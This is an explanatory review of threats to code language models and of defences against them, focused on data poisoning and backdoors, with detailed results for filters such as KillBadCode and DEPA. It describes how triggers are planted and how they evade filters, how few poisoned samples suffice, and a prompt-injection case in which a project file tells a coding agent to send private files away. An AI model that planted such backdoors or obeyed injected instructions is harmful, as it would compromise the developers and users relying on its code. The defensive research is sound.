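# Defending code language models before, during and after training

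## Code language models, their lifecycle and the threats at each stage

A code language model is a language model that reads, classifies, searches, repairs or writes program code. It learns from very large collections of source code, usually mixed with ordinary text. It can predict the rest of a function from its start, or predict a label such as "vulnerable" or "safe" for a finished function. Programmers use these models to complete code, translate programs between languages, and find and fix bugs.

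Faults in a code language model can spread to the software it helps write or check. A programmer who accepts an insecure suggestion passes it on to everyone who runs the program, and a company that screens its code with a tampered model may miss the very flaws an attacker wants hidden. Security researchers have therefore studied how to attack and defend these models. Most published defences work at only one stage, by cleaning the training data, changing the training process, or inspecting the finished model and its inputs. A 2024 literature review proposed combining defences from all three stages but did not test the idea experimentally. The proposal seems sensible, though a combination may not work better than the best single defence.

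Code language models vary widely in size. CodeBERT, from 2020, is a small model that researchers usually fine-tune for one task, such as deciding whether two functions do the same thing. It is the most common model in the security experiments collected by the 2024 review. Programmers today mostly use much larger models that write code on request. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, divides these into general-purpose families, such as GPT and Claude, and specialised ones, such as StarCoder and Qwen-Coder. It reports that success rates on HumanEval, an early benchmark of short programming problems, have risen from single digits to above 95%. Some products, such as GitHub Copilot, began by completing code inside an editor. Others are coding agents, in which a model uses tools to read files and run commands until it has finished a task.

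### From a public repository to a programmer's editor

A model's lifecycle runs through data collection, training, fine-tuning, release, use and updating. Qwen (2026), Alibaba's model-building team, described most of these stages in its technical report on Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model for coding agents. The team collected source code in 370 programming languages from GitHub, a public site for hosting software projects. It added web pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web, and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Qwen chose what to collect, but strangers wrote it, and anyone with a GitHub account can publish code that the next collection may pick up.

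Qwen produced some of the new model's training text with an earlier, larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct, which rewrote web pages into cleaner text and generated questions and answers from them. If someone had tampered with the earlier model, it could in principle have corrupted this data, so a developer who wants clean data also has to check which models produced it.

In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of code), and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, after each batch to reduce its errors. Qwen took an existing base model and continued this process on trillions of tokens, including roughly 600 billion tokens of repository-level code, from which the model can learn how a project's files depend on one another. Qwen then fine-tuned the model on curated examples: in-house data, records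 of agents that had completed tasks, and questions about documentation. Developers of coding agents also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward based on the result. Qwen generated about 800,000 programming tasks with tests that check answers automatically. The developer controls all of these steps, except for the content of any outside data.

Qwen then published the weights of both the base model and the instruction-following version. After publication, the developer can no longer control copies, and anyone can download the weights, fine-tune them and upload the result under a similar name. A company that keeps its weights private avoids this, but it has to guard the files and the service customers use to access the model.

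Commercial products often have a longer chain of suppliers. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, evaluated candidate base models and picked Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued the pretraining on a large mix of data, most of it code, and then applied reinforcement learning in environments that imitate real sessions in its editor. The finished agent can edit files, run shell commands and search the web. Moonshot added that Cursor accessed the model through a hosted training and inference platform run by a third company, Fireworks AI, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Customers could not see much of this chain at first. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reported that the launch post did not name Kimi as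 the starting point. Cursor followed the same recipe for the successor, Composer 2.5, and did not disclose the data it had added, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

This division of labour limits what any one defender can do. Cursor can clean the code that it adds, but not the data Moonshot's model had already learned from. Moonshot can test its weights before release, but it does not see the repositories that Cursor's customers open. A customer can restrict what the agent may do on a particular machine, but has no say in the training. Defending a model "across its lifecycle" therefore depends on either one organisation controlling every stage or several sharing information, and in the Composer case neither is guaranteed.

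### The main threats

Poisoning means placing harmful samples in the data a model learns from. Suppose an attacker publishes many projects whose code opens encrypted connections without checking the other side's identity. A completion model trained on those projects may then suggest code that also skips the check.

*A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of this threat by the attacker's access. In data poisoning, the attacker knows nothing about the victim's model or training process and can only leave samples where the developer may collect them. In model poisoning, the attacker controls part or all of the training, for instance by fine-tuning a public model and offering the tampered copy for download. Early data-poisoning experiments it reviews reached success rates of up to 100% on a completion system built on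 GPT-2, a 2019 model.

Yang and colleagues also argue that a realistic data poisoner can supply less than 5% of the training set, and note that some published attacks assumed more, in one case up to 20%. At today's scale, even 5% seems to overestimate what an attacker could supply, since it would be 30 billion of Qwen's 600 billion tokens of repository-level code. But a fine-tuning set can be far smaller, so a low percentage of it may be only a handful of files. This is one reason to treat fine-tuning as a separate stage.

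A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, the trigger. A model that detects vulnerabilities might work normally on almost all code but label any function "safe" if one of its variables has a particular name. Poisoning is the usual way to plant a backdoor, but it can also be used without one to make a model worse for everybody. Triggers have included variable names, dead code (statements that never run) and rewrites that leave the program's behaviour unchanged. The trigger has to look ordinary to a human reader, and the model has to keep working well on normal inputs, or the developer will notice. Models can also learn backdoor-like behaviour from clean but biased data, without an attacker. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) studies how to detect these natural backdoors.

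To create an adversarial example, an attacker changes an input slightly, usually without changing what the program does, until the model errs. Renaming one variable in a vulnerable function, for example, may flip a detector's answer from "vulnerable" to "safe". The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model. A backdoor's trigger works because the model learned to react to it, either from someone's tampering or from bias in the data, whereas an adversarial example exploits errors that the model makes anyway. The attacker therefore has to search for one. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which changes will disrupt its output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the answers.

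Memorisation is a threat to the people whose code is in the training data. If a programmer once uploaded a file with a password in it and a model's developer collected that file, the model may print the real password when a stranger asks it to complete a similar configuration file. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that such extraction works especially well on sequences that are rare, duplicated or over-represented in the data. They distinguish it from membership inference, where the attacker only wants to know whether a given sample was in the training set. An owner of private code may want to know the same thing, in case somebody trained on it without permission.

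Model copying is theft of the model itself. In the simplest case, an attacker steals the weights file. A rival without access to the file can send a commercial model many thousands of programming questions and train a cheaper model on the answers.

Finally, prompt injection causes a model or the application around it to treat content from an attacker as instructions. Indirect injection, where the instructions are in something the agent reads while it works, matters most for coding agents. For example, a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent opens a documentation file in a project from the internet that contains an instruction to send private files elsewhere. This attack doesn't change the model's weights or its training data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang stress that the harm depends on the authority the application has delegated, since a plain chatbot would produce bad text, while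 an agent with a command line may carry out the instruction.

The table lists these threats by lifecycle stage. It combines the attacker models of Yang and colleagues with those of Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, and the last column shows when each type of defence acts.

| Stage | Threat | What the attacker must control | Type of defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data collection | Data poisoning, with or without a backdoor | Some code or text that the developer will collect | Before training: filters for suspicious samples, records of where data came from |
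| Data collection | Secrets or restricted code in the training set | Nothing at this stage; the leak comes later | Before training: removal of secrets and duplicates, licence checks |
| Pretraining | Model poisoning | Part of the training process or its infrastructure | During training: access control, training methods that resist backdoors |
| Fine-tuning | Poisoned examples, or a backdoor in the starting model | Fine-tuning data, or the model that the developer starts from | Before, during and after training: data audit, changed training, tests of the result |
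| Release | Tampered copy of the weights | The download channel or a plausible account on it | After training: signed files, scans for backdoors |
| Use | Adversarial examples | The input | During training: practice on such examples. After training: input checks |
| Use | Extraction of memorised data | Queries | Before and during training: fewer duplicates, privacy-preserving training. After training: output filters |
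| Use | Model copying | Many queries, or access to the weights file | After training: query limits, watermarks, protected storage |
| Use in an agent | Indirect prompt injection | A file, web page or tool result that the agent will read | After training: few privileges, isolated execution, human approval |
| Updating | Fresh poison, or a tampered update | New training data or the update channel | Before and after training: repeated data checks, signed updates, a way to roll back |

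The best stage to defend against an attack may not be the stage at which the attack happens. Attackers present adversarial examples to a finished model, but a common defence is to train the model on such examples beforehand. Backdoor poisoning happens early, but a defender may detect it only when the trigger appears in an input.

### What "pre-training defence" means

The 2024 review sorts defences against backdoors into pre-training, in-training and post-training defences. Machine-learning engineers use two of these terms differently, as names for phases of training. They call the long first phase pretraining and what follows it post-training. Qwen, for instance, puts supervised fine-tuning under the heading "Post-training". In the review, a pre-training defence finds and removes poisoned samples before any training takes place. A post-training defence starts only when all training has ended,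 including the phase that engineers call post-training.

The terms before-training, during-training and after-training defence avoid the clash. A before-training defence acts on the data. A during-training defence changes the training process, for example the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors. An after-training defence acts on the finished model or on its inputs and outputs. Some after-training defences begin with trigger inversion, a search for the pattern that most easily forces a given output. They then use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove the association between that pattern and the output. Others leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs.

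When several developers train a model in turn, "before training" means before a particular training run. Filtering the code that Cursor uses to further train Kimi K2.5 is a before-training defence for Cursor. This filtering can't remove a backdoor that the base model might already contain, so Cursor would need the methods for finished models to address that risk.

### How researchers measure attacks and defences

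The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the output that the attacker wants. Lower is better for the defender. For a backdoor in a classifier the 2024 review gives a stricter formula:

ASR = (inputs where the tampered model gives the target answer once the trigger is present, and where a clean model would not have given it) ÷ (all inputs in the test)

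The extra condition excludes answers that the model would have given anyway, but it can also lower the maximum possible ASR. For example, if the attacker's target is "safe" and a clean model already labels 400 of 1,000 functions "safe", at most 600 functions can count as successes, and a perfect attack scores 60%. Experimenters can avoid this by testing only on inputs whose normal answer differs from the target, but ASR figures from two papers are comparable only if both did the same. The definition of success also varies with the task. In code generation, it may be the presence of an insecure line, and for adversarial examples it is usually any wrong answer where the model was right before. Studies of code search often report instead how far the attacker's snippet rises in the ranking.

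The false positive rate is the share of clean samples or inputs that a defence wrongly flags. Even when the rate looks small, most flagged items can be clean, because clean items vastly outnumber poisoned ones. For example, if 1,000 of 100,000 training samples are poisoned, a filter that catches 90% of the poison with a false positive rate of 10% removes 900 poisoned samples and 9,900 clean ones. Eleven in twelve of the samples it removes are therefore clean, and 100 poisoned samples remain. Only an experiment on the trained model can establish whether those 100 are enough to plant a backdoor.

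Clean performance is how well the model does its task on inputs that nobody has tampered with. For a classifier, this is accuracy. For generated code, many older studies report BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, or CodeBLEU, which also compares the code's structure and data flow. Overlap is a weak substitute for running the program, since a single wrong character can break code that otherwise matches the reference.

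A defence should be reported with all of these measures that apply to it, because a filter that rejects every sample brings the ASR to zero but leaves no training data. A low ASR also holds only for the attacks tested. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, may do much better, so a defence tested only against older attacks deserves less confidence than its results alone would justify.

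### The proposal of 2024

The review that proposed combining defences systematically surveyed research on the security of code language models. It covers 68 papers published from 2018 to August 2024, selected from 12,142 candidates after duplicates were removed. Of the 68, 56 dealt with attacks and only 13 with defences; some papers covered both. Nine of the 13 defence papers concerned adversarial examples. Of those nine defences, five mainly changed the training inputs, one modified the model and three relied on an additional model.

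That left four papers on defending against backdoors, the only ones the authors found. Two described before-training defences that look for poisoned samples in the data. The third described a during-training defence that alters the loss function. The fourth described an after-training defence that hides one line of an input at a time and checks for a sudden change in the model's answer.

The proposal is one paragraph in a chapter on challenges and opportunities. It notes that research on defence has lagged behind research on attack. It then asserts that defences covering several scenarios have greater potential than defences covering one, and that protecting both data and model before, during and after training can make code language models more secure. Data protection means preventing tampering with the training data and stopping private code from being leaked or used without permission.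 Model protection means preventing tampering with the model's behaviour and weights and stopping the model from being copied. The paragraph names no specific defences to combine, cites no study that combined any, and reports no experiment.

This is a reasonable research suggestion, but it is weak evidence that a cross-stage combination, meaning two or more defences from different stages on the same model, works better than a single-stage defence. The same chapter gives some grounds for doubt, since it reports that before-training filters often have high false positive rates, and that after-training defences become very resource-intensive as models grow and can harm normal performance. Stacking such defences may combine these drawbacks, and the proposal does not weigh them against the expected gain.

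The counts are also two years old, and the literature has grown since. Recent attack papers include *Poison with Style* (2026), on poisoning large code models, and *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026), on backdoors in the instructions people use to customise a general model for programming. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) examines triggers made of harmless-looking rewrites, and ways to mitigate them. There are also more defences for finished models. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) is about testing a model without access to its weights, and *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) is about stopping backdoors while a model generates Verilog, a language for designing chips. The review's figure of four backdoor defences therefore describes the field as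 of August 2024, not its current state.

Newer surveys also use the lifecycle to organise their material. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* has a safety chapter that runs from the origin and cleaning of training data to secure execution for agents. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide the lifecycle of language-model systems into eight stages. They are less optimistic than the 2024 review about combining defences, because they think defences built for a single point "rarely compose". However, classifying defences by stage does not show what happens when two of them run on the same model.

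### Two questions inside one proposal

The proposal combines two claims that need different experiments. One is that several defences stop a single threat better than one defence does. For example, to protect a vulnerability detector from a backdoor, the developer could filter the training data, train on what remains with an altered loss function, and screen inputs once the detector is in use. To test whether this helps, an experimenter has to run the same attack against each defence alone and against all of them together, and compare attack success rate, false positives and clean performance. The baseline should be the best single defence, because almost any combination would look good against an undefended model, even if one component provided all the protection. The combination may add little if its parts miss the same attacks, for example if a natural-looking trigger escapes both the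 data filter and the input check.

The other claim is that defences against different threats can work in the same model. A developer may want to remove poisoned samples, limit memorisation and make the model robust to adversarial examples. Each measure changes the data or the training and could undo part of what another achieves. Testing this claim requires a different experiment, in which researchers apply one defence, measure the threat it addresses, add a defence against another threat, and measure the original threat again. The result may be good even without any improvement, as long as nothing gets worse.

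Three backdoor defences might be redundant with one another but each compatible with protection against memorisation. Two measures might also work very well together against backdoors but make the model leak more of its training data. A developer can sometimes avoid combining backdoor defences by using only the strongest one, but it is harder to avoid combining defences against different threats. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give a privacy example in which a defence against memorisation does not help if a retrieval system shows users documents they should not see, and access rules for the retrieval system do not protect secrets written into the model's instructions. A developer who faces more than one of these problems needs a defence for each, whether or not researchers have tested those defences together.

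## Experiments on cleaning the training data

Experimenters usually judge a before-training filter by its recall, the share of poisoned samples it flags. Many papers also report precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision depends heavily on the poisoning rate, the share of all samples that are poisoned. A filter that flags samples at random has a precision of 5% when 5% of the samples are poisoned and 20% when 20% are, so a precision or F1 score is hard to interpret without the poisoning rate.

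A good score also does not guarantee that the attack fails. Of the filter studies below, only the one on KillBadCode retrained models on the filtered data to check whether the attack still worked.

### Filters that start from a poisoned model

Spectral signatures come from research on image classifiers. A model that has learned a backdoor has to represent the trigger somewhere in its internal numbers, and this may push the poisoned samples away from the clean ones. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, describes the procedure. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, poison included, and uses it only for analysis. For each sample x, the defender reads a vector R(x) from the model's encoder, the part that turns the input into numbers, and subtracts the mean vector R̄. A singular value decomposition of all these vectors then gives the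 directions along which they vary most. If v₁ is the top direction, the outlier score is

s(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v₁)²

and the defender removes the samples with the highest scores. Code is more varied than images, and its poison may not line up along a single direction. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, who adapted the method to code, therefore used the top k directions. The natural extension of the score adds up the squared projections:

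s(x) = Σⱼ ((R(x) − R̄) · vⱼ)², for j = 1 to k

The score only ranks the samples, so the defender still has to choose a cut-off. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) follows an earlier implementation that removes 1.5 times the number of poisoned samples. An experimenter knows how many samples are poisoned, but a real defender has to guess.

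Activation clustering also needs a model trained on the suspect data. The defender records the activations of the model's last hidden layer for every sample, compresses them to a few dimensions, and clusters them into two groups. If one group is suspiciously small, the defender treats its samples as poisoned. This relies on the model reaching its answer differently for poisoned samples, by reacting to the trigger instead of the rest of the code.

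Spectral signatures and activation clustering both did poorly in a comparison by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*. The team poisoned 1% of the training data for four tasks (defect detection, clone detection, code search and code repair), using five ways of planting triggers. Spectral signatures caught on average 26% of the poison in defect detection, 7% in code search and about 1% in the other two tasks. Activation clustering caught more but discarded between a quarter and a third of the clean data. It was also erratic, finding 99% of the poison from one attack on code repair and 14% from a close variant.

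However, Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which spectral signatures reached over 90% precision at the same poisoning rate, on triggers made of dead code. Those studies used different tasks, models and settings, and it isn't clear which of these explains the gap. A developer with an unfamiliar data set can't know which result to expect.

CodeDetector, introduced in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), searches for the trigger itself. It again begins by training a model on the suspect data, then uses integrated gradients to score how much each token of an input contributed to the model's output. Integrated gradients moves the input gradually from an empty baseline to the actual code and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token along the way. CodeDetector scales the scores within each sample and keeps the tokens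 that score above 0.5.

Many influential tokens are perfectly legitimate, so CodeDetector next checks which of them do damage. It inserts each candidate into every sample of a test set and measures the model's performance again. If p is the original performance and pᵢ the performance with token i inserted, CodeDetector treats the token as a trigger when

(p − pᵢ) / p ≥ 0.3

and flags every training sample that contains it. Unlike a ranking, this test can also end with no flagged samples at all, if no token causes a large enough drop.

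Li and colleagues tested it on five data sets with 2% poison. It found all the poison when the triggers were inserted words, renamed identifiers, rewritten constants or fixed pieces of dead code. Precision ranged from 73.5% to 99.5%, which at this poisoning rate implies a false positive rate below 1%. Recall fell to 41% when a language model had written a different trigger for each sample, because there was no single token to find.

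Sun and colleagues could not reproduce the good results. They rebuilt CodeDetector from its paper, describing its code as not open-source, although Li and colleagues link to a repository. The rebuilt version performed so poorly that they left its scores out of the main paper. They plausibly attribute this to triggers that are whole statements made of ordinary tokens, where no single token activates the backdoor. In their example, the most harmful token lowered the model's F1 by only 0.01, far short of the 30% drop that CodeDetector requires. Li and colleagues inserted dead code with an unusual variable name, which may be why the original version detected it.

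### Filters that test how natural the code looks

Code written by people is repetitive, and a simple statistical model can predict much of it. An inserted trigger tends to break the pattern. ONION, a defence from natural-language processing, looks for such breaks by deleting one word at a time and checking whether a language model predicts the remaining text better. When Sun and colleagues tested it on code, it wrongly flagged over 60% of clean samples on average, because many harmless tokens also look out of place in a particular snippet.

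KillBadCode, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, applies the same deletion test but pools the evidence from the whole data set. The defender first trains a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it, on about 2,000 snippets known to be clean. For each suspect snippet s, KillBadCode computes the cross-entropy H(s), a measure of how surprising the snippet is to this model. It then deletes one token at a time and records every case in which the surprise falls. The total for a token t is

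Δ(t) = Σ max(0, H(s) − H(s without t)), summed over all snippets s that contain t

KillBadCode treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers and removes every sample that contains any of them. A trigger's total grows because it stands out in every snippet the attacker changed, while an odd but harmless token may stand out in only one.

Larger language models made the filter worse. On one defect-detection set, its false positive rate was 3.8% with the 4-gram model, 65% with CodeBERT, and 93% with the much larger CodeLlama. Sun and colleagues explain that the larger models use the whole snippet for each prediction, so one strange token barely affects them. Tokenization matters just as much. When the team replaced CodeLlama's tokenizer with CodeBERT's, which splits code into coarser pieces, average recall in defect detection fell from 100% to 8%.

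With the better settings, recall was 100% in all 20 combinations of task and attack. The abstract gives an average false positive rate of 8.3%, while the 20 individual rates average about 6.8%. They run from 0.5% to 23%, with the highest rates for renamed variables. At 1% poisoning, a rate of 8% means that the developer loses about eight clean samples for every poisoned one. (The paper also lists precision values of 78% to 100%, which cannot be right for a set with so little poison.)

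Retraining CodeBERT models on the cleaned data cut the average attack success rate from 99% to 34% in defect detection, close to the 31% for a model trained on unpoisoned data, and from 100% to 4% in clone detection. In code search, the attacker's snippets fell from the top 5% of the ranking to around the middle. Performance on clean inputs hardly changed, so removing some clean samples by mistake did little harm. The billion-parameter model StarCoder-1B gave a similar result in defect detection.

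In code repair, an attack counts as successful only when the model outputs a particular malicious program, which a clean model never did. After filtering, the model still output that program for 15% of triggered inputs in one of the five attacks. It could hardly have learned the program if the filter had really removed every poisoned sample, so some poison probably survived, or something else went wrong in the experiment.

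The team also tried adaptive attacks that choose triggers to look natural, and recall stayed at about 95%. An attacker could go further and use a word too common to raise suspicion. Sun and colleagues tested one that appears in 61% of the Python snippets, but it made a weak backdoor because the model had already seen the word with many different outcomes. This is an advantage of the approach, since a trigger rare enough for the model to learn easily is also easier to find.

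KillBadCode's design limits it in three ways. It ignores comments and other text outside the code. It always selects ten tokens, so it will discard samples even from a clean data set. It should also work less well when the poison is very sparse, because it pools evidence across snippets, and a trigger that occurs in only a few of them cannot build up a large total. Sun and colleagues only tested poisoning rates from 1% to 50%.

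In *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed a filter called DEPA specifically for dead code. They reasoned that a line of code usually does one thing and that an attacker adds dead code in whole lines, so DEPA works with whole lines. It uses a 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama to compute perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token.

Take a file of n lines together with its description in plain language. DEPA deletes each line j in turn and computes the perplexity Pⱼ of what remains. The score of line i is the average over all the versions in which some other line is missing:

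score(i) = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ − Pᵢ) / (n − 1)

The sum is the same for every line, so line i's score is high exactly when Pᵢ is low. This happens when deleting the line makes the rest of the file much easier to predict. DEPA flags the file if any line scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above the file's mean score.

At 5% poisoning, DEPA located the dead code within poisoned files with an average accuracy of 85%, compared with 20% to 41% for versions of ONION. Two standard tools for finding unused code, Vulture and Pylint, marked none of it as dead. DEPA was much worse at identifying which files were poisoned, with an average F1 of 0.28. Tsai and colleagues do not report recall and false positives separately, but if DEPA caught every poisoned file, this score would mean that about five out of six flagged files were clean. Such errors are likely because DEPA compares each line only with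 others in the same file, and most files have some line that stands out.

Still, DEPA's F1 of 0.28 is better than ONION's 0.09 to 0.14. A filter that flagged everything would score about 0.10 on the same data. A stricter threshold of 1.9 standard deviations raised DEPA's F1 to 0.45. An adaptive attack that searched for inconspicuous dead code lowered it to 0.19. All these tests used Python, where line breaks usually separate statements, and DEPA may do worse in languages that allow several statements on a line.

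The table compares the main results. The ranges for the filters Sun and colleagues tested are averages per task. The false positive rates for CodeDetector follow from its precision and recall.

| Filter | Study | Poisoning rate | Recall | False positive rate | Attack success after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral signatures | Sun and colleagues | 1% | 1–26% | 3–13% | No figure |
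| Activation clustering | Sun and colleagues | 1% | 17–55% | 26–34% | No figure |
| CodeDetector | Li and colleagues | 2% | 100% for four trigger types, 41% for generated triggers | Under 1%, and about 1.4% for generated triggers | No figure |
| KillBadCode | Sun and colleagues | 1% | 100% | 2–10% | 34% in defect detection, 4% in clone detection and code repair |
| DEPA | Tsai and colleagues | 5% | No figure (F1 of 0.28) | No figure | No figure |

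KillBadCode has the best evidence here, though it comes from the team that invented it, and the models are small by current standards.

### Poison without a trigger

All of these filters depend on a trigger that leaves some trace, but an attacker who wants a code generator to write insecure programs may not need a trigger. Improta studied an attack in which each poisoned sample pairs an unaltered task description with code that works but contains a vulnerability. The model learns to give insecure answers to certain kinds of request, which ordinary users make without knowing about the attack.

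She fine-tuned three small models (CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5) on about 1,200 Python samples, of which 0% to 20% were poisoned. She tried to find the poisoned samples with spectral signatures, activation clustering and static analysis, which scans code for known dangerous patterns without running it. For static analysis she used Semgrep, which needs no trained model.

Spectral signatures did best on CodeT5+ with 20% poison, where half of the flagged samples were poisoned, but the filter found only a quarter of the poison. Recall was low partly because the filter flagged only about a tenth of the data set, so it could have found at most half of the poison. The number of flagged samples doesn't explain the low precision on CodeBERT, though. Precision there was 5% at 5% poisoning, the same as random guessing, and 3% at 20% poisoning, well below it.

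Activation clustering reached an F1 of at most 0.40. It did worse on unpoisoned data, wrongly flagging between 1% and 61% of it depending on the model and the clustering algorithm. A developer seeing such a result could not tell whether the data had been poisoned or the algorithm was an unlucky choice.

Semgrep found around 60% of the poisoned samples at every poisoning rate. With 60 poisoned samples in the set, it caught 35, missed 25 and flagged 80 clean ones. Its advantage is that it searches for the vulnerable code itself, which is present whether or not the attacker used a trigger. But it can only recognise vulnerabilities that have a rule, and an attacker can run Semgrep beforehand and keep only the samples it doesn't flag. It would also help little against a backdoor in a vulnerability detector, where the poisoned code may be harmless and the damage comes from its false label.

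Improta did not test CodeDetector, KillBadCode or DEPA. They seem unlikely to do much better, because the poison is insecure code of a kind that programmers write every day, with no unnatural text or inserted token to find. Other researchers have retested some of these filters on natural backdoors, which pose a related problem because nobody planted them. Her study is small and measures only detection, not how often the models produced vulnerable code, so it can't show whether removing 60% of the poison would have weakened the attack.

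### When the poison is very sparse

Most experiments on filters use poisoning rates of 1% or more. Wang and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic, since an attacker would have to change 5,000 functions in a data set of 500,000 to reach 1%. They fine-tuned CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART at far lower poisoning rates for code summarisation, in which a model describes in words what a function does. With one poisoned sample in a training set of 10,000, the attack success rate was zero. In nearly all their set-ups, it first passed 80% at between three and nine poisoned samples.

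Filtering with spectral signatures caught none of the poisoned samples in two sparsely poisoned data sets, one with 8 poisoned samples in 10,000 and one with 20 in 300,000. The 8 samples were enough for a working backdoor, since CodeT5+ models trained on the smaller set had an attack success rate above 90% for every trigger type.

However, the test was hard for the filter. It could flag only 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned, which meant 12 in the smaller set and 30 in the larger one. The result shows only that the poisoned samples did not rank at the very top, so a defender willing to discard 5% of the data might have caught some of them. The vectors also came from a separate CodeBERT model, which may not have learned the backdoor from so few examples, in which case the filter would have had nothing to detect.

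The training setup also favoured the attack. Wang and colleagues used a batch size of one, so the model updated its weights after every sample and each poisoned sample got its own update. At 0.1% poisoning, the average attack success rate fell from over 80% with this setting to under 5% with batches of 32. Adding enough clean data also weakened the attacks. With 20 poisoned samples in the full set of 454,451, the best attack succeeded 14% of the time and most of the others less than 3%.

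The results suggest that the number of poisoned samples matters as well as the percentage. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the attack failed with 10,000 samples, one of them poisoned, but worked with 200,000 samples, 20 of them poisoned.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on general language models, with results that point the same way. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, intended to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

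The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The team found a similar pattern when it fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the attack.

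At Qwen's scale, the 5% limit from the survey by Yang and colleagues would be billions of tokens, whereas the 250 documents contain about 420,000. If the finding also holds for code, an attacker needs far less than 5% of the training data, and diluting the poison in a large training set protects the model much less than the set's size suggests.

It is an open question whether the constant number holds for code models. Souly and colleagues did not train any, and making a model produce gibberish is easier than making it insert a subtle vulnerability in the right place. They say that more complex behaviour may need more poisoned data. They also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the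 backdoor. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, well below the largest current models, so applying the constant number to those is an extrapolation.

### A worked example: ten samples left

Suppose a developer has 100,000 training samples, of which 100 are poisoned, and a filter with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 5%. The filter flags 90 of the 100 poisoned samples and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. The developer discards these and trains on the remaining 94,915 samples, 10 of which are poisoned. The poisoning rate falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%.

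Losing the clean data is probably tolerable, since performance changed little in the KillBadCode experiments. A developer who wanted it back could review the 5,085 flagged samples by hand, at 30 seconds each, in about 42 hours. But only one in 56 would be poisoned, and people are not good at spotting them. When Li and colleagues gave programmers about 30 seconds per sample, the programmers rated code with a renamed identifier as almost exactly as natural as clean code. To recover clean samples automatically, Sun and colleagues suggest training a model on the filtered data, using it to predict the labels of the flagged samples, and restoring those where the prediction matches the existing label.

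The ten remaining samples seem unlikely to plant a backdoor in pretraining, since 100 documents were too few in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but they could plant one in fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues got high attack success rates, at least on CodeT5 and CodeT5+, from ten poisoned samples among 10,000 and from 20 among 100,000. They did not test ten among 95,000, which is half as many poisoned samples as in the second case. The attack would probably fail with batches of 32, but it would be unwise to assume that it fails with a fixed trigger and a batch size of one.

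It also matters which ten samples remain. If the filter misses one poisoned sample in ten at random, the remaining samples amount to a weaker version of the original attack. But CodeDetector and KillBadCode remove every sample that contains a token they have identified, so they tend to catch all the samples with a given trigger or none of them. An average recall of 90% could then mean that the filter stops nine attackers completely and lets all of the tenth attacker's samples into the training set.

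An attacker who knows about the filter can also compensate for it by planting more documents. If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents and the filter removes 90% of them, the attacker has to plant 2,500. If it removes 99%, the attacker has to plant 25,000. This may be enough to deter someone who has to get every document past the maintainers of real projects, but it is less of an obstacle to someone who can publish thousands of files automatically. The developer doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure the attack success rate to check whether the filter was good enough. This is a practical reason to follow it with a defence that acts later.

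## Experiments on changing the training process

A during-training defence has to work with poisoned samples still in the data. The developer in the last example has ten left and cannot tell which they are, but can still decide how the model learns from them. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, increasing the batch size alone made the attacks fail far more often.

### A loss function that discounts unlikely tokens

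Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, changed the loss function. They first fine-tuned ordinary models on poisoned data and measured them after every epoch (one full pass through the training set). Performance on clean inputs stayed roughly level, while the backdoor appeared late and abruptly. In one run, the attack success rate jumped to nearly 90% by the third epoch. The models first learned the patterns that most samples share, and only later learned the link between the trigger and the malicious output. The researchers attribute this later stage to cross-entropy, the usual loss function.

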